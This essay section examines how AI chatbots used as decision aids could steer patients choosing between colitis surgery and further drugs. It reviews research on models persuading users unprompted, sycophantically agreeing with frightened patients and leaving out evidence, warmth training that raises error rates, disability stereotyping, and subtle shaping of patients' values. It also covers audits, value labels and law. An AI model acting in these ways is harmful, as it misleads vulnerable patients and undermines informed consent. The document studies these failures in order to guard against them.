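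Basu also tried six revisions to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the heart case, and none had a statistically significant effect. Having the model score each treatment against several criteria and having it report its own default leanings first each raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four out of eight to five. Having it list the patient's values before answering made its recommendations slightly less responsive to those values.

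Basu's pilot used two cases and ran each version once, and the models rated their own advice. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested, so patients can't use his figures to choose an app now. But the method is inexpensive, and the designers of a colitis aid could repeat it with their own cases whenever they changed the underlying model.

### Pressing the evidence too hard

An aid could present accurate evidence about adaptation but press it so hard that the patient ends up in an argument. For example, a patient mentions the stoma bag, and the chatbot replies that most people adjust. When the patient doubts this, the chatbot cites a survey, then tells a story about a swimmer with a stoma, then reminds the patient that people often underestimate themselves.

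A model can steer patients without being instructed to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026), an audit of five models, found that they used persuasive strategies in everyday conversations where users had only asked for information or advice. They used emotional appeals more often when the subject was mental health. Poungpeth also compared the models' replies with people's replies on Reddit, and suggests that differences in their strategies may help explain why users see models as objective. Patients may not think to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm for surgery as they would a surgeon's.

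Giving someone a good reason is a way of persuading them, so a model that uses many persuasive strategies isn't necessarily manipulating people. The tests for steering are a better guide than a count of strategies, especially the tests of whether the aid mentions people who did badly after treatment and whether it lets the patient disagree.

Developers can also make models more persuasive on purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight prompting strategies and three kinds of additional training. It found that training and prompting affected persuasiveness more than model size did, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The conversations were about politics, so the effect may differ in size when patients discuss their own operations. But a hospital that instructed its chatbot to "help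 patients overcome unrealistic fears of surgery" would be giving it a persuasive goal, perhaps without realising it.

Conversing with patients may add to an AI system's influence on them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that exchanges over several turns may persuade people better than single messages. It also warns that overconfident answers could anchor clinicians on a wrong decision, so the software's notes could mislead a surgeon too.

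One remedy is for the aid to present the evidence once, answer any questions about it, and return to it only if the patient does. A few patients would miss a useful reminder, but the aid would not treat every objection as a reason to continue.

### Agreeing with a frightened patient

The opposite danger is that the AI system leaves out evidence when the patient is upset. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is called sycophancy. This probably comes partly from training on people's ratings, because people like answers that agree with them. If the colitis patient writes that nobody would want a partner with a stoma, a sycophantic chatbot might call this an understandable reason to try the third drug and not mention that many people with stomas have partners.

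*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) describes a similar problem. Someone with an irrational fear asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, and the model lists unlikely possibilities in a soothing tone. A therapist would instead try to arrange experiences that contradict the fear. The colitis patient's worries are more realistic, since stomas do sometimes leak, but sympathy alone would still not correct a mistaken forecast.

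Training a model to be warmer can make this worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to answer more warmly and compared them with the originals on questions with checkable answers.

| Question put to the models | Extra errors by the warm versions |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
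| The user also says they are sad | 11.9 percentage points |
| The user also suggests a wrong answer | 11 percentage points |

On medical exam questions, the warm versions had an error rate 8.6 percentage points higher. Retraining three of the models in a cold style had no such effect, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the extra errors. Just instructing models to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently.

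Anyone designing an aid for frightened patients will be tempted to make it warm, and ordinary testing may not reveal the drawback, because most of the warm versions in this experiment did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. However, the models tested are now old, and a forecast of life with a stoma can't be marked right or wrong the way an exam answer can.

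*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a decision closer to the colitis patient's. The study used the records of 67 people in Melbourne with unruptured brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging sections of an artery. An aneurysm may never burst, and treatment has its own risks. A team of specialists had recommended watching 49 patients and treating 18.

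Narayan and his co-authors gave Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro four versions of each case. The first was a clinician's description, and the second gave the same facts in the patient's own voice. The other two added either a fear of treatment or a fear of going untreated to the patient's account. The researchers ran every version five times and took the most common recommendation.

When a model gave a definite recommendation both times, the recommendation stayed the same in 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the versions compared. The models did not simply tell patients who feared treatment to avoid it. Claude more often gave these patients no clear recommendation, doing so in 13 of the 67 cases, compared with four when the patient expressed no fear.

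Narayan and colleagues criticise this as unhelpful to patients who most need guidance. But a chatbot could be right to decline to choose between surgery and a drug for the colitis patient, provided it still gave the evidence. A category such as "no clear recommendation" doesn't distinguish a careful account of both options from a vague suggestion to ask a doctor.

Adding fear moved ten recommendations towards the specialists' choice and 18 away from it. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five. The models also agreed with the specialists in most cases before fear was added, so even random changes would more often have moved recommendations away from the specialists' choice.

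The wording of the answers changed more clearly than the advice. When patients feared leaving the aneurysm untreated, 85% of Gemini's answers opened with empathy, compared with 40% when they feared treatment. The first set of answers also used more confident language than any other in the study. Patients may find it hard to question advice that is kind and confident, whichever treatment it favours.

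These were single messages, and sycophancy may increase over a longer conversation, as it did in earlier research on medical conversations that Narayan and his colleagues cite. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) reports that models complied with illogical medical requests despite having the information to recognise the mistake. A mistaken forecast is much subtler than an illogical request, so a chatbot could easily leave it uncorrected.

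### Low expectations and cheerful stereotypes

A model could also give the patient a false picture of disabled people's lives. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled people to develop 12 categories of harm, including stereotyping, bad advice, and pity or glorification. They gave 175 prompts to three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and judged 23.6% of the 525 answers harmful.

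More than half of the prompts were deliberately hostile, such as a request for reasons why people with visual impairments should not vote. The ordinary prompts are more relevant to a decision aid, and 13.9% of the answers to those were harmful. One ordinary prompt was the question of whether amputations leave people "less than whole", which a patient facing an amputation might well ask a chatbot. Both evaluators judged the answers to it harmful.

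The evaluators, who had experience of disability, often disagreed. Two people judged each answer, and a fifth member of the team settled the 143 cases where they differed. Of the answers they agreed on, they judged 17.5% harmful. They agreed least about pity, barely more often than chance. One person may find "I'm so sorry you're facing this" kind, while another takes it to mean that life with a stoma is a tragedy. A single reviewer with a stoma therefore couldn't confirm that an aid's tone suits everyone.

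*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared 21 older models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to versions that mentioned a disability. The answers to the disability versions tended to be more negative in tone and to contain more errors. Depending on the model, between 23% and 57% of these answers scored at least 5% worse for quality. These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because random variation would also make some answers worse, and another language model did the scoring. But the examples include plain mistakes, such as suggesting wheelchair accommodations to blind people. A comparable mistake would be giving the colitis patient practical advice meant for people with colostomies, whose stomas usually produce much firmer waste.

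In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three older AI models write social media posts as people with various disabilities, then compared these with Reddit posts by disabled people. The models' posts were much more positive and left out many of the difficulties described in the real posts. However, people who are struggling may be more likely to post about their disability, so the Reddit posts may overstate how hard disabled people's lives generally are.

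The models' posts also associated subjects such as careers and entertainment more with people who had no stated disability. Software can therefore sound encouraging while portraying a disabled life as more limited. If a chatbot tells the colitis patient how brave people with stomas are but never mentions their jobs or nights out, its praise may strengthen the focusing illusion.

*Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025) describes another experiment cited by Bombieri and colleagues, in which models filled in a survey as imaginary people. The models gave lower life satisfaction ratings when the person was described as disabled, but their ratings were also far too high in general. Without a stated disability, the averages ranged from 7.4 to 8.1, compared with about 6 in a real American survey. A model could therefore exaggerate the gap between disabled people and others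 while overestimating both groups' satisfaction.

These studies don't support one general correction, such as an instruction to be more positive about disability. They cover general descriptions of disability and conditions such as blindness and deafness, but not the choice of a stoma. Designers would have to ask their own model many times and in many ways how people with stomas fare, and compare its answers with the best survey results.

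### Helping patients work out what they value

A chatbot may influence what patients care about as well as what they expect. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) worry that models could subtly steer people towards certain values while helping them clarify their own. The order or wording of the questions might imply how much weight patients should give to length of life relative to its quality.

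For the colitis patient, the question "Would you rather have a stoma or keep having flares?" assumes that the third drug will fail. "Would you accept a stoma to get your old life back?" assumes that surgery will restore it. Neither question gives a false figure, but a patient who answers several like them may end up with a list of "my values" shaped largely by the software's questions. Allen and his co-authors also worry, as Raskoff does about nudges, that the tool could settle an uncertainty before patients have settled it themselves. Patients may also defer to a computer because it seems more objective than they are.

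Allen and his co-authors nevertheless favour using language models in consent. They point out that a house buyer would consult websites, relatives and a lawyer, which they call "scaffolding" for autonomy, whereas formal consent to an operation often centres on one conversation with a doctor. Patients sometimes don't ask a question because they think it is trivial, and a chatbot would let them ask it at any hour, in their own language, as often as they liked. It could also help them define a vague value such as "independence" more specifically, for example as being able to change a stoma bag without help.

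*Consent-GPT*, an earlier proposal, makes a similar case for handing consent conversations to a model. It cites research in which patients spent longer on consent with AI systems while their satisfaction and knowledge stayed high. Like the trials of decision aids, this research doesn't show that patients' forecasts improved.

Allen and colleagues also argue that influence is unavoidable and that software makes it easier to examine. Nobody can review everything a surgeon has said about stomas over ten years, but a hospital can store a chatbot's answers and look for patterns. This is an advantage, although the records don't explain why the model gave those answers.

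A rise in surgery wouldn't by itself show that a chatbot had steered patients, so Allen and his colleagues suggest checking whether choices fit patients' stated values and stay stable, how much patients remember, and whether they felt in control and can explain their reasons. Asking patients to explain their reasons could also reveal mistaken forecasts that a score of how well choices match values would miss.

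### Labels, fixed wording and review

Labels disclosing the values in medical AI are one safeguard that could make steering easier to notice. According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, a group led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School proposed such labels. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system influenced by a hospital that earns money from scans might recommend an MRI, while one set up by an insurer might recommend waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but the patient should know that money may have influenced it.

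Testers would produce a label by putting a system through many cases in which values conflict and comparing its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. They could report on the label, for example, that the system tends towards aggressive treatment. A useful label would have to be specific. GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4 for Basu's heart patient and 3 for his cancer patient, so a single figure would have misdescribed both. Testers would need to replace published test cases regularly, because they may end up in the training data of later models.

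A colitis aid would need a label describing how it behaves, such as how often it still mentions people who did badly after surgery when a patient seems keen on the operation. Patients would learn very little from a statement that it "respects autonomy".

Designers could also have doctors and people with stomas, rather than the model, write the most sensitive passage, a short account of the evidence on adaptation that includes the spread of results and what remains unknown about the drugs. The software would show this passage word for word, and the model would answer patients' practical questions. The passage would be less personal, but a committee could check it. This wouldn't be enough alone, because the model could still introduce the passage with "Here's some good news" or withdraw it as soon as the patient objected.

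Auditors would therefore have to read whole conversations. They could send the aid pairs of imaginary patients with identical medical facts, one calm and one terrified, and check whether both received the same evidence. Rare failures require a lot of reading. If the aid left out the passage in 2% of conversations, the chance of finding no example among 150 random ones would be:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Auditors who reviewed 150 conversations would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed logging system, MEDLOG, that would record what medical AI does and the clinical context. Such logs would contain what patients wrote about sex, disgust and money. Patients should know who can read the logs, or they may stop asking the questions that make a chatbot useful.

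Allen and his colleagues also propose that a physician first discuss goals and values with the patient and introduce the software. The patient would then talk to the software for as long as they like, and it would produce a report of their questions, concerns and possible misunderstandings. Finally, the physician would read the report, discuss what is still unclear and confirm the patient's consent.

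A summary of the conversation would give the colitis patient's surgeon a chance to notice that a refusal depends on a false belief about travel, but it can also steer the surgeon. "Patient is anxious about body image" and "patient values an intact body" might describe the same conversation but call for different responses. The patient should be able to read and correct the summary before the surgeon sees it. Clinician review also depends on the surgeon's having a fair view of life with a stoma, and it doesn't help patients who consult a chatbot alone.

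*Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) responds to the scaffolding proposal by asking who is responsible for a misleading presentation. It proposes a charter that would name who is responsible if the framing contributes to a poor decision, and would require telling patients that AI is shaping the information. 2021 World Health Organization guidance, quoted in *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, also recommends making the use of machine learning in treatment plans part of informed consent. Disclosure lets patients decline to use the software, but patients who accept it still can't see which facts it left out.

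### What the law and developers' principles cover

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't extend to software that advises patients. A colitis aid for surgeons might therefore avoid regulation as a device, while a version for patients might not. A general chatbot may fall outside these rules because its maker doesn't market it for medical use, even though patients use it that way.

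Device rules mainly concern safety and effectiveness, so an aid could satisfy them while telling patients only about people who are content with their stomas. Other laws could apply to a hospital's chatbot, including the Section 504 rule against disability discrimination. According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights*, Susan Wolf, a law professor who helped write the proposal for value labels, argues that evaluators should check AI systems against patients' established rights. When an aid presents evidence about adaptation, evaluators would then test whether it respects the right to refuse treatment as well as whether its facts are correct.

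Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation when this is likely to cause such harm.

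A company that secretly tuned a chatbot to frighten patients into unnecessary operations could well break this law. The ban would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with anxious patients because of how its developer trained it, or to an aid that presses accurate evidence too often. Most of the distortions in these experiments resemble the latter two cases more than deliberate manipulation.

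Developers' own principles go further in some respects. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It also treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which is close to the test of whether a message survives disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which described how its models should behave, told them not to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own.

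These documents describe the companies' aims for their models, and the companies also want those models to be likeable. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. That warmth may help a frightened patient, but it could also make a model less likely to question the patient's forecast. A hospital can't tell from a company's published principles how often that happens.
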